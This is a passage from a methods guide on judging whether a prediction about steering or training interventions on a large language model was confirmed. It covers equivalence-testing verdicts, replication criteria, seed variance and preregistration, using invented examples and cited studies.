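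## Deciding whether the prediction was confirmed, partly met, refuted or left open

When the target model's results arrive, the team compares the confidence interval of the observed effect with the predicted range and the smallest effect of interest, both of which it fixed beforehand. The smallest effect of interest is the size below which the team would treat the intervention as doing nothing for its purposes.

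| Verdict | Position of the confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Wholly inside the predicted range |
| Partial effect | Wholly above the smallest effect of interest and wholly below the predicted range |
| Refuted as absent | Wholly below the smallest effect of interest |
| Overshoot | Wholly above the predicted range |
| Open | Anywhere else |

The prediction has failed if the effect is partial, absent or larger than predicted. An effect whose interval lies entirely below zero also counts as absent, but the team should add that it went the wrong way.

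Confirmation also requires that the contrast with the matched control lie wholly above the smallest effect of interest, and that every protected ability pass the non-inferiority rule from the previous section. If the effect is in the predicted range but the data are inconclusive on one of these conditions, the verdict is open. If the data show that a condition is not met, for example because the whole interval for a side effect lies beyond the budget, the prediction has failed. A team that recorded its prediction as a contrast applies the five verdicts to the contrast itself.

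### An invented example

Suppose the team in the invented case predicted that its intervention would close 65% to 95% of the 20-point gap. It set the smallest effect of interest at 20% of the gap, or 4 points, because a cause that accounts for less than that would be minor. It also set a side-effect budget of 1 point on a test of general knowledge. These are its results, with 90% confidence intervals.

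| Quantity | Result | Interval | Needed for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closed by the intervention | 35% | 25% to 45% | Wholly between 65% and 95% |
| Gap closed by the control | 15% | 5% to 25% | No requirement |
| Contrast | 20% | 6% to 34% | Wholly above 20% |
| Change in general knowledge | −0.8 points | −1.6 to 0.0 points | Wholly above −1 point |

The effect easily passes a test against zero. The interval extends 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of 6.1 points, so the effect is 5.8 standard errors above zero. The team could truthfully report a highly significant improvement.

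The prediction fails, and the verdict is a partial effect. The interval starts above 20% and ends at 45%, well short of 65%.

The contrast between the two effects is less certain. If their errors are independent, its interval extends √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 percentage points on either side of 20%. That excludes zero, so the intervention did better than the control, but the team can't tell whether the part of the effect specific to its explanation reaches the smallest effect of interest. Assuming independence probably makes the interval too wide, because the unmodified model's errors cancel when one effect is subtracted from the other. If all three scores are equally noisy, the interval narrows to between 10% and 30%, which still leaves the question open.

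The team has not shown that the side effect is within the allowed limit either. The data are compatible with any loss from 0 to 1.6 points. If the measured loss stayed at 0.8 points, the team would have to narrow the interval from ±0.8 points to less than ±0.2 to show that it is, which would take more than 16 times as many questions.

The team should therefore report that the intervention closed 35% of the gap instead of the predicted 65% to 95%. It should also report that between 6% and 34% of the gap is specific to the explanation, and that a loss of more than 1 point in general knowledge remains possible.

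Other results would have led to other verdicts.

| Gap closed | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (72% to 88%) | Confirmed | Also requires, say, a contrast of 65% (52% to 78%) and a side effect of −0.1 points (−0.7 to +0.5) |
| 80% (72% to 88%) | Open | The side effect is still −0.8 points (−1.6 to 0.0) |
| 80% (60% to 100%) | Open | The estimate is exactly as predicted, but the interval extends past both ends of the range |
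| 25% (15% to 35%) | Open | The effect may be partial or absent |
| 10% (3% to 17%) | Refuted as absent | The effect is significantly above zero but too small to matter |
| 108% (100% to 116%) | Overshoot | The modified model does better than the reference model |

A verdict can be open even when the data rule out the prediction. In the fourth row, the interval of 15% to 35% lies entirely outside the predicted range, so the only doubt is whether the effect is partial or absent. Teams should list the verdicts that remain possible, so that "open" does not hide a failed prediction.

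Confirmation requires a precise measurement. Suppose the true effect is 80% and the standard error is 6.1 percentage points, as in the example. The whole interval then falls inside the predicted range only 59% of the time. If the true effect is 70%, which is also in the range, this happens only 20% of the time. For an 80% chance of confirming a true effect of 80%, the interval can extend no more than about 8.4 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The team can calculate the chance of confirmation before it intervenes. If that chance is low, the team needs more data or a different test.

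### Equivalence testing

The verdict rule is based on equivalence testing, which drug researchers developed to show that two treatments differ too little to matter. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (Lakens, Scheel and Isager, 2018) explains how psychologists can use it to reject effects at least as large as the smallest effect of interest. An ordinary significance test can't do this because any study can produce a non-significant result if its sample is small enough, as *Replication of null results* points out.

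The method uses two one-sided tests, one against each end of an interval:

distance from lower end = (observed effect − lower end) / standard error

distance from upper end = (observed effect − upper end) / standard error

Two one-sided tests can show, at the 5% level, that an effect lies within a predicted range. Each test subtracts one end of the range from the estimate and divides by the standard error. The result must be above about 1.645 for the lower end and below about −1.645 for the upper end. In the example, a partial effect lies between 20% and 65%, the estimate is 35%, and the standard error is 6.1 percentage points. The results are (35 − 20)/6.1 = 2.5 and (35 − 65)/6.1 = −4.9, so both tests pass. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval fits between 20% and 65%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. Running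 two tests requires no correction because both have to pass.

Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which the same estimate leads to two different conclusions. Researchers tire people by making them carry heavy boxes and want to show that this hardly affects their mood. They decide a difference of less than half a point on the mood scale is too small to matter, and they measure a difference of −0.32. With 15 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 in each group, it runs from −0.498 to −0.142, so mood got worse, but by less than the researchers care about.

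The chapter also describes tests for whether an effect lies within a predicted range and whether it exceeds a minimum. The verdict rule uses one interval for all of these tests.

An explanation sometimes determines the smallest effect of interest. Lakens cites a study of whether women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle, supposedly as a signal to men. Redness increased, but by less than the human eye can detect. This refuted the hypothesis despite being in the predicted direction, because men couldn't see the change. An explanation of a model's behaviour may have a similar minimum. For example, if the explanation is that one mechanism causes most of a gap, an effect of 10% of the gap is too small to support it.

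### Criteria for judging replications

Researchers who repeat a published experiment have to decide whether their result, often a smaller effect, agrees with the original. A team testing a small-model explanation faces much the same problem in a transfer test, where the small-model experiments are the original study and the experiment on the target model is the replication.

There is no agreed way to decide whether a prediction was confirmed. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 findings from 164 papers and judged the results by 13 criteria. The share of papers that replicated successfully depended heavily on the criterion. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

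| Criterion for success | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The original and replication data, combined, show a significant effect | 75% |
| Small telescopes | 69% |
| The replication's effect lies in the prediction interval | 51% |
| The replication is significant and shows the same pattern | 49% |
| The original effect lies in the replication's confidence interval | 29% |

The spread arises partly because not every criterion could be applied to every paper, but also because most of these criteria treat a shrunken effect differently.

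Suppose the target model shows exactly half the effect found in the small models, measured very precisely. This is a success under the significance criterion, because the effect is still above zero, but a failure under the criterion in the last row, because the narrow interval around the new result excludes the original effect. Under the verdict rule, an effect of 40% instead of 80% is partial.

Simonsohn (2015), in *Small telescopes*, proposed judging a replication by what the original study could have detected. Researchers calculate the effect size that the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting, then test whether the replication's effect is significantly smaller. If it is, the replication has failed, because the original study was too small to provide good evidence for such an effect. A replication that is merely noisy will usually not meet this standard for failure,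 so the method separates uninformative replications from real failures.

For an ordinary test at the 5% level, the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting is about 1.52 times that study's standard error. Whether half the original effect is large enough therefore depends on how precise the original study was.

Researchers can also judge a replication by a prediction interval, like the one in the third section. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, give a version for an average that allows for the replication's sample size:

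M ± t × √(SD²/N₁ + SD²/N₂)

M and SD are the average and standard deviation in the original study, N₁ and N₂ are the two sample sizes, and t is the usual multiplier. In their example, an original study of 50 people has an average of 98.59 and a standard deviation of 14.76, so a replication with 100 people should have an average between 93.45 and 103.73. Researchers can calculate this interval before the replication starts, as a team does with its predicted range.

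When the original study is noisy, its prediction interval is wide and may include an effect half the size of the original. The table compares the two methods, again assuming that the second study is very precise and finds exactly half the original effect. The percentages are shares of the original effect.

| Original effect divided by its standard error | Small telescopes threshold | Small telescopes verdict | 95% prediction interval | Prediction interval verdict |
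|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 61% | Failure | 22% to 178% | Success |
| 3.5 | 43% | Success | 44% to 156% | Success |
| 5.0 | 30% | Success | 61% to 139% | Failure |

The two methods give different results in the first and last rows because small telescopes tests whether the original study was sensitive enough to detect an effect of the new size, while the prediction interval tests whether chance could explain the difference between the two studies' results.

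Small telescopes would be far too lenient for most transfer tests. The five small models in the third section closed 80% of the gap on average, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the threshold would be only a few percent of the gap. The 35% in the invented case would pass easily. The method is more useful when the small-model experiments were noisy, because the threshold then gives a reasonable minimum for the smallest effect of interest.

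Prediction intervals are better suited to a transfer test. But counting every result inside the interval as a success makes success easier when the data are poor. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* found a similar problem with the original studies' confidence intervals. Of 97 replicated effects, 43% fell inside them, almost double the share of original effects that fell inside the replications' intervals. The paper attributes this to the small original samples, which made the original intervals wide. The verdict rule requires the whole confidence interval of the target model's result to lie in the predicted range, so noise in that result doesn't make success easier. The rule can't correct for a predicted range that was too wide.

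A range derived from small models already includes some of their measurement noise, so requiring the estimate's whole interval to fit inside that range partly counts noise twice and makes confirmation harder. A team could instead accept any estimate inside the range, but it should then say only that the result is compatible with the prediction.

Many tests will be inconclusive. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, calculated how seven of these methods perform at the sample sizes in the data from Tyner and colleagues. They concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide. For methods that compare the two effects directly, a very large replication could not make up for a small original study. Likewise, in a transfer test, adding questions for the target model can't make up for having too few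 small models. Hedges and Schauer explain that a test of whether two studies agree has less power than either study has to detect its own effect, because the comparison includes both studies' errors.

The replication projects also show why a predicted range may be too high. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive findings, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to report a positive finding, so some of the fall from 0.25 to 0.10 was to be expected. A team can overestimate an effect in the same way if it tries ten interventions on small models and picks the most successful one for the target model. Part of that intervention's lead is probably due to luck, so the team should run it again on small models with new seeds and derive the predicted range only from the new runs.

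### Test questions and training runs

A confidence interval is reliable only if it includes the relevant sources of variation. Teams often calculate it from the number of test questions, which is correct for some claims but makes the interval much too narrow for others.

Suppose a modified model and an unmodified model each answer 5,000 questions. The interval based on those questions shows how much the difference between the models might change with a different set of questions. It doesn't show how much the difference might change if the team trained both models again with new seeds, because all 5,000 answers from each model depend on the same training run. An unusually lucky run could raise a model's score across the whole set, and asking more questions wouldn't show how much scores vary between runs.

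Activation steering involves no new training run, so the interval based on questions is often enough. The team can claim an effect on the model it steered, but not on one trained from a different seed.

When the intervention acts during training, one large run with it and one without can show only that this modified model scored higher than this unmodified one by a certain amount. The explanation is usually broader and concerns the intervention's average effect across seeds. To test it, the team needs an estimate of the variation between seeds. If the team can't afford more large runs, it has to use an estimate from smaller models.

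In the invented case, suppose small models trained with different seeds have scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, or 5% of the 20-point gap. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

√2 × 5% = 7.1%

of the gap. If the interval of 25% to 45% came only from the test questions, the team has to add this variation to its standard error of 6.1%:

√(6.1² + 7.1²) = 9.3

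The 90% interval becomes 35 ± 15.3, or 19.7% to 50.3%. It extends just below the smallest effect of interest, so the verdict changes from partial to open, with partial and absent both still possible. The predicted range of 65% to 95% is still excluded. Even with unlimited questions, the interval would extend almost 12 percentage points on either side of the estimate, and only more training runs could reduce that.

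The standard deviation borrowed from smaller models is also uncertain. If the team estimates it from five seeds, the true value could be up to 2.4 times as high, at 95% confidence. With ten seeds the factor is about 1.6, and with twenty about 1.4. The team should train several seeds at two or three small sizes, with and without the intervention, since the intervention may change the variation as well as the average. It should express the variation in the same unit as the prediction. If the variation shows no clear trend with size, using the largest estimate is a cautious choice. If it grows with size, the team has to extend the trend to the target model.

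The target model's own checkpoints offer a rough check on how much its benchmark scores might vary if it were retrained. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1B models with different starting values and ten with different orders of training data. The benchmarks whose scores fluctuated most over the last checkpoints of a single run were mostly also those whose final scores varied most between models. Across benchmarks, the checkpoint fluctuations accounted for 82% of the differences in how much final scores varied with starting values, and 86% of the differences in how much they varied with data order.

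A team can use this relationship by measuring both kinds of variation in its small models. If the standard deviation is 1 point between seeds and 0.5 points over the last checkpoints, the ratio is 2. If the target model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the estimated standard deviation between its seeds is 0.8 points. This assumes that the ratio stays the same as models grow, which the experiment on 1B models didn't test. A team also can't tell from one run's checkpoints whether the whole run is an outlier, like the few that *PolyPythias* found among its 45. Averaging the last checkpoints barely reduces the difference between seeds.

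A miss is stronger evidence against a prediction when the measured scores are less noisy. When Heineman and colleagues used smaller models to predict a 13B model's scores on four benchmarks, the errors were all about 2% to 3%, but the 13B model's own scores fluctuated more on some benchmarks than on others. An error of that size was probably a real fault in the prediction where the scores were steady, but could have been chance where they fluctuated more.

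### Whether a partial effect deserves credit

Researchers disagree about how to judge an explanation when an intervention produces only part of the predicted effect. Some would give the explanation credit according to how close the result came to the prediction. Others would count it as a failure until a revised explanation passes a new test.

The case for graded credit starts from the information that a verdict discards. Results of 25% and 60% could both be partial effects in the invented case, although the second nearly reached the predicted range. Smith, Zheng and Gelman, in *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research*, object to scoring preregistered predictions only as right or wrong. In one of their examples, researchers predict that a relationship will be statistically significant. The prediction succeeds even though the relationship has changed between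 the pilot study and the experiment. They propose a continuous score instead:

score = average error on the new data − average error in cross-validation

In cross-validation, researchers leave out part of the original data, predict it from the rest and measure the error. Subtracting this error accounts for how inaccurate the method already was on data like those used to build it.

For the five small models from the third section, predicting each result from the average of the other four gives a typical error of 4.5 percentage points. A target model at 35% is 45 points from the predicted 80%, and subtracting the typical error gives a score of 40.5. At 60%, the score would be 15.5. A lower score is better, and zero would mean the target model was as predictable as the small ones. Meehl's index also gives some credit to a prediction that narrowly misses.

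Another argument for graded credit is that a large model is never an exact copy of a small one. Devezer and Buzbas (2026), in *The Difference Between “Replicable” and “Not replicable” is not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, object to adding up yes-or-no verdicts from replications, because exact replications are rarely possible and the experiments differ in ways that matter. Tyner and colleagues think the verdict on any single study matters little in the long run, because explanations improve as evidence accumulates. That is less reassuring when each test requires an expensive training run and few others will follow.

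The argument for counting a partial effect as a failure is that an explanation becomes almost impossible to refute if any effect in the right direction counts in its favor. Lakens describes this problem with directional predictions. When a replication finds only a tiny effect, the researcher can say that the true effect must be a bit smaller than expected, and can say the same after the next replication. A team could likewise defend its small-model explanation by lowering its estimate from 80% to 35%, then to 15%, without ever admitting that a prediction had failed.

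Graded scoring also gives much less credit when it takes other explanations into account. Suppose the third section's rival explanation had also been recorded before the test. It holds that the cause matters only half as much in the large model, and it predicts that the intervention will close about 40% of the gap. If both predictions have a margin of 15 percentage points on either side and the errors are normally distributed, a result of 35% is about 35,000 times as probable under the rival explanation as under the original. The exact figure depends heavily on the assumption about errors, but the result clearly favours the rival. The original explanation may still be right that the cause exists, but that doesn't distinguish it from the rival, which also includes the cause.

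The dispute therefore depends largely on when the weaker explanation was proposed. If somebody wrote it down before the result, with its own range, it has passed a real test. If the team thought of it afterwards, it still needs a test, as does the retrieval explanation that Yamaguchi and colleagues offered for the benefits of bracket training.

The stricter view is better for the verdict, because a prediction of 65% to 95% has failed if the effect is 35%, whatever the team concludes about its explanation. The continuous score is still useful for deciding what to do next. An effect just short of the range might justify checking the dose or the trend with model size, while one barely above the smallest effect of interest suggests looking for another cause. Publishing the estimate, its interval and the score alongside the verdict keeps all the information that supporters of graded credit want.

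Before the team can claim support for a revised explanation, it has to derive a new prediction from the explanation and test it on results it hasn't yet seen. If the team thinks a second mechanism causes most of the remaining 65% of the gap, it could predict that an intervention on that mechanism will close a further 40% to 60%. If it thinks the original cause gets weaker as models grow, it could predict the effect in a model of intermediate size, which would take much less compute to test than another large run. Repeating the original intervention on the same target model and finding 35% again would show only that the measurement was reliable.

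## Registering the prediction and handling departures from it

Preregistration gives readers a time-stamped record of a team's predicted range, measures and verdict rule, so they can see whether the team changed any of them after seeing the results.

### What to freeze and when

If the invented case were a steering experiment, the team might register the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Explanation | One cause, acting through a named mediator, produces most of the 20-point gap |
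| Target model | Exact version, numerical precision and a hash of the parameter file |
| Measures | Share of the gap closed on 5,000 listed questions, and the change in the mediator |
| Predicted range | 65% to 95% of the gap, with the same effect at every model size |
| Dose | Relative strength of 0.30, with 0.15 and 0.60 as neighbouring doses |
| Control | Random directions that disturb unrelated outputs equally |
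| Side-effect budget | A loss of 1 point in general knowledge |
| Verdict rule | The five verdicts, with a smallest effect of interest of 20% of the gap |
| Exclusions | One new attempt at each unreadable answer, which then counts as wrong |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, so readers can check that they have the same version. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that companies may update a hosted model without renaming it, so a model's name is not enough to identify its version. Vaccaro also recommends registering prompts word for word and, if another model grades the answers, that model's version and prompt.

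The exclusion rule can decide the result. Suppose steering garbles 10% of the target model's answers but raises its accuracy across all questions from 50% to 57%. If the team counts garbled answers as wrong, the intervention closes 35% of the gap. If the team excludes them, accuracy becomes 57/90 = 63.3%, and the intervention seems to close 67% of the gap, just inside the predicted range.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested automatically optimised prompts for classifying text. One prompt produced no usable label for 79 English comments, 16% of the English test set. As registered, they excluded those comments from the results for every prompt. They then checked that counting the missing labels as wrong led to the same verdicts.

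The team can't always set every number at once. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) propose registering in two stages. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the metrics and the methods they will compare. Before testing, they record the finished model, any changes to the first plan and whether they have already looked at the test data.

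A team testing a small-model explanation can do something similar. It first registers the rules for calculating the final range and steering coefficient, along with everything else in the plan. It then measures the unmodified target model, uses the rules to calculate the two values, and registers them before it intervenes, so that the baseline measurements can't influence the choice of method.

### Pilot runs on the target model

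Teams often want a pilot run to check that their code works, but a pilot that includes the intervention can reveal roughly how large the effect is, and a team that has seen this is no longer predicting it. If steering changes whether the model is right on 20% of questions, a pilot with 200 questions measures the change in score with a standard error of about 3 points, which is precise enough to suggest that the gain will be nearer 7 points than 16.

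A safe pilot leaves out the comparison the prediction is about. The team can test its code on another model, or on the target model with the steering strength set to zero. When Hofman and colleagues tried out their procedure with six PhD students, they let the students examine the data beforehand but shuffled the outcome columns, so the students could see how common each outcome was but not what predicted it. In *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how models fix software, the researchers doubled one model's limit on reasoning tokens without looking at the difference between the conditions they were comparing.

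A team that already knows part of the answer should say so. The registration for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) states that the pilot had already shown the direction of two hypotheses. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) predicts trends across models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and notes that values for the 27B base model were already public. Predicting such a trend correctly is less impressive when one end of it is already known.

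### What each kind of record proves

| Record | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Commit, a saved version in a code repository | The text of the plan and the date on the team's computer | That the date is genuine, unless the hosting site also recorded when the team uploaded the plan |
| Entry in a public registry | The text of the plan, with a date from an outside body | That the team had not already run the experiment |
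| Peer-reviewed registered report | The same, and that reviewers approved the plan before the official study | That nobody ran the experiment privately beforehand |

*Layered Mutability* (2026) acknowledges that readers must take the researchers' word for the date of a commit in a private repository. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) gives hashes for 16 registration documents, but notes that depositing the documents later can't prove when the researchers wrote them.

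Commits are still useful if researchers compare commit times with run times. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) does this for 88 predictions. The commit came before the run for 83 of them and did not for two, and the other three had no recorded run time. *The Recall Trap* calls a plan "pre-registered" only if the researchers committed it before any of the data existed. It calls another plan "design-committed" because the researchers committed it on the day they first saw the main result.

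A registry lets a team show that its prediction existed by a certain date without revealing its ideas. For *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), the researchers registered hashes of their files with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, at four points in the project. They kept the entries private until the paper appeared, and readers can now check the released plan against the first hash. This takes little effort, so it is a sensible minimum for any transfer test.

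In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the study, and the journal agrees to publish the results if the team follows it. The team then has less reason to present 35% as a success. Reviewers may also notice a missing control before the team pays for a large training run. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) knew of no journal in language research that offered registered reports.

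### Recording departures from the plan

Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept changes to a plan if researchers report them and give their reasons. Researchers should also record when they made each change, which results they had seen by then and, where possible, the result under the original plan, so that readers can judge the change.

A departure from a registered prediction should be judged mainly by what data the team had seen when they made it. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) therefore separates changes made before any confirmatory data existed from later ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) numbers its departures. One of them, made before data collection, lowered the pass mark for a numerical check from 0.99 to 0.97. The result was 1.0000, which passes under either threshold.

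A more important departure in that study involved the causal test, which the plan required for any model that passed an initial check. The 14B model passed, but the researchers postponed its test under a spending limit they had also registered. Readers can therefore see that the causal claim is untested in the largest model.

The original criterion should stay in the record even if the team finds a better one. Marchenko and Somov predicted that the best prompt would raise the lowest accuracy among six languages by no more than 0.031, their estimate of the most that chance would produce. The gain was 0.034, so the prediction failed. When they recalculated the limit from the final prompts, it was 0.044, and the prediction would have held. The new limit is probably a better estimate of chance, but they still counted the prediction as a miss.

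A team that replaces a criterion should report the verdict under the original criterion first. If the team can't run the registered test, for example because a company has withdrawn the target model, the verdict is undecided.

### The debate over preregistration

Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the main archive of language research that mentioned preregistration. They proposed preregistration questions for different kinds of study. Before an error analysis, for example, researchers would state which errors they expected to find.

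Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied with a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic of preregistration. They concluded that it should apply only where mistakes have serious consequences, because other researchers can usually repeat a language experiment quickly and correct any mistakes. But they suggested that preregistration should perhaps be compulsory for training very large models, since few others can repeat that work. This exception would cover many transfer tests.

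The sceptic objects that preregistration discourages exploration. Researchers who studied how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, for example, could hardly have known in advance which differences between languages would matter. The supporter replies that exploratory work needs no registration if researchers label it as exploratory.

*Not One Belief* (2026) shows how researchers can handle departures from a registered prediction. It first reported that both of its registered hypotheses had failed, then followed up an unexpected pattern in the same data. It labelled everything else exploratory, apart from two later preregistered studies. In a transfer test, most exploration happens in small models before registration, so registration restricts little of it. The sceptic's worry that a badge for registered work would push students towards safe hypotheses is harder to answer.

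A second objection is that experiments on language models are so quick that researchers can run them first and register afterwards, which would make the record worthless. Vaccaro argues that quick runs make registration more necessary, because readers never see the ones that researchers discard. In a simulation, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

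Even well-intentioned researchers may go back to the test data after registering a plan. Hofman and colleagues asked their six students what they would do if a model scored worse than expected on the test data. Three described steps that involved using that data again, although they had just registered a plan. For steering experiments, which may take only minutes, the best protection is a test on questions or models that nobody on the team has used.

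The third objection, which is correct, is that preregistration can't fix a weak theory. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and add that language research has many effects without explanations. A team can register a range of 65% to 95% on a hunch, and a result of 80% would then provide little evidence about the team's explanation. Registration can only expose the weakness, by requiring the team to show how it calculated the range from the explanation and the small-model data.

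### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent p-hacking, which means trying different versions of an analysis until one gives the desired result. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it along with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the test on the first qualifying model released after registration, so that nobody has seen the result before registration.

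They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether a person or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such AI was widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, 14 released before they registered the experiment and six released after. They counted a false effect when a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

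| Test | False effects | Absent in the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| First model after registration, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The last row is a subset of the first two. It has only seven cases, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the rest.

Many of the food-diary effects were probably noise. A model that chose days at random would reach the threshold of 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Among combinations that had crossed the threshold on one model, 27% did so again on the next, compared with 24% of all usable results, so tuning on the earlier model gave almost no advantage. New diaries might have exposed these false effects just as well as a new model did. On the peer reviews, tuning kept some of its advantage, with 26% crossing the threshold again compared with 12% of all results.

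Waiting for a new model without registering would not have been enough. Four of the six later models still showed a false effect with at least one combination, which a researcher could have found by searching after the release. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built real differences into the food-diary data, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

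For a transfer test, the main benefit of registering the prediction before the model is released is that the team can't learn the result from a pilot first. The public release date is also evidence that the team had not already run the experiment, which an ordinary registry entry does not provide.

The team has to register rules instead of a named model. It might choose the first model with 60 to 80 billion parameters that any of five listed developers releases with published weights, since steering requires access to activations. It also needs formulas for the dose and the predicted range, and a rule for moving on to the next model if the chosen model has no gap to close.

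The new model will probably differ from the small ones in data and design as well as size, which makes a shortfall harder to explain. Effects can change a lot between models. Marchenko and Somov found four significant gains from optimised prompts on one model, but none carried over when they tried the same prompts on two others, and three of the eight new results were significant losses. A team that trains its own target model avoids this problem because it controls the training recipe, and it gets the same protection from pilot leakage. Marin, for example, registered loss forecasts for its own training.

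### How registered predictions have fared

Marchenko and Somov registered 18 predictions after long experience with their measurements. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. For instance, they expected the lowest-scoring category of text to change for at least 8 of 22 prompts, but it changed for none.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) tested whether training a model repeatedly on the same worked solutions makes its reasoning easier to damage later. Of 70 predictions with numerical thresholds, 17 failed. Sheikh added another 17 predictions during revision, and 7 of those failed. In one test, Sheikh predicted that the repeatedly trained model would lose at least 10 points more than the comparison model, and it lost 6.9 more. In another, the predicted difference was at least 5 points and the result was 0.2. Under one type of later training, the effect ranged from 12.6 to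 61.1 points between versions of the experiment. Given these results, Sheikh rightly claims only the direction of the effect.

A failed prediction can also lead to a better test. One researcher predicted that small transformers (at most 13 million parameters) would not retain information they did not need for predicting the next token. The registered limit was that the accuracy of recovering such information could be at most 0.10 higher for a trained model than for an untrained one. For the starting point of a maze, it was 0.15 higher. The researcher revised the explanation and registered new predictions for web-server logs. One of them held. Under the revised explanation, a running count should have been absent, but the difference in accuracy for that count was 0.22 after a correction for position, even further over the limit than the maze result.

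Evidence from social science suggests that researchers tend to overestimate effects. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, although their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Field expertise did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Researchers who work on neural networks may err differently. In the function-vector study, for example, many of Nadaf's predicted ranges were too low.

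The number of successful predictions means little by itself, because a cautious researcher can succeed by predicting wide ranges. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026) reports that 19 of 28 scored predictions held, but calls the count "bookkeeping, not a success rate" because some criteria were stricter than others. Predictions from one study also share data and assumptions, so one mistake can cause several failures.

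A record becomes more useful if the researcher gives each range a probability. With ten independent predictions and correctly calibrated 90% ranges, six or fewer results would fall within their ranges only about 1% of the time, so a count that low is strong evidence that the ranges are too narrow. Eight or fewer would do so 26% of the time, so a count of eight would show very little.

A team's predictions may also miss mostly in one direction. If its effects on large models have averaged 60% of what it predicted, it might expect its next prediction of 80% to come out at 48%. It shouldn't lower the registered range for that reason alone, because the explanation still implies 80%, and a range around 48% would test the team's knowledge of its own errors. It can register 48% separately as its forecast. A result close to 48% would mean that the team forecast well even though the explanation's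 prediction failed.
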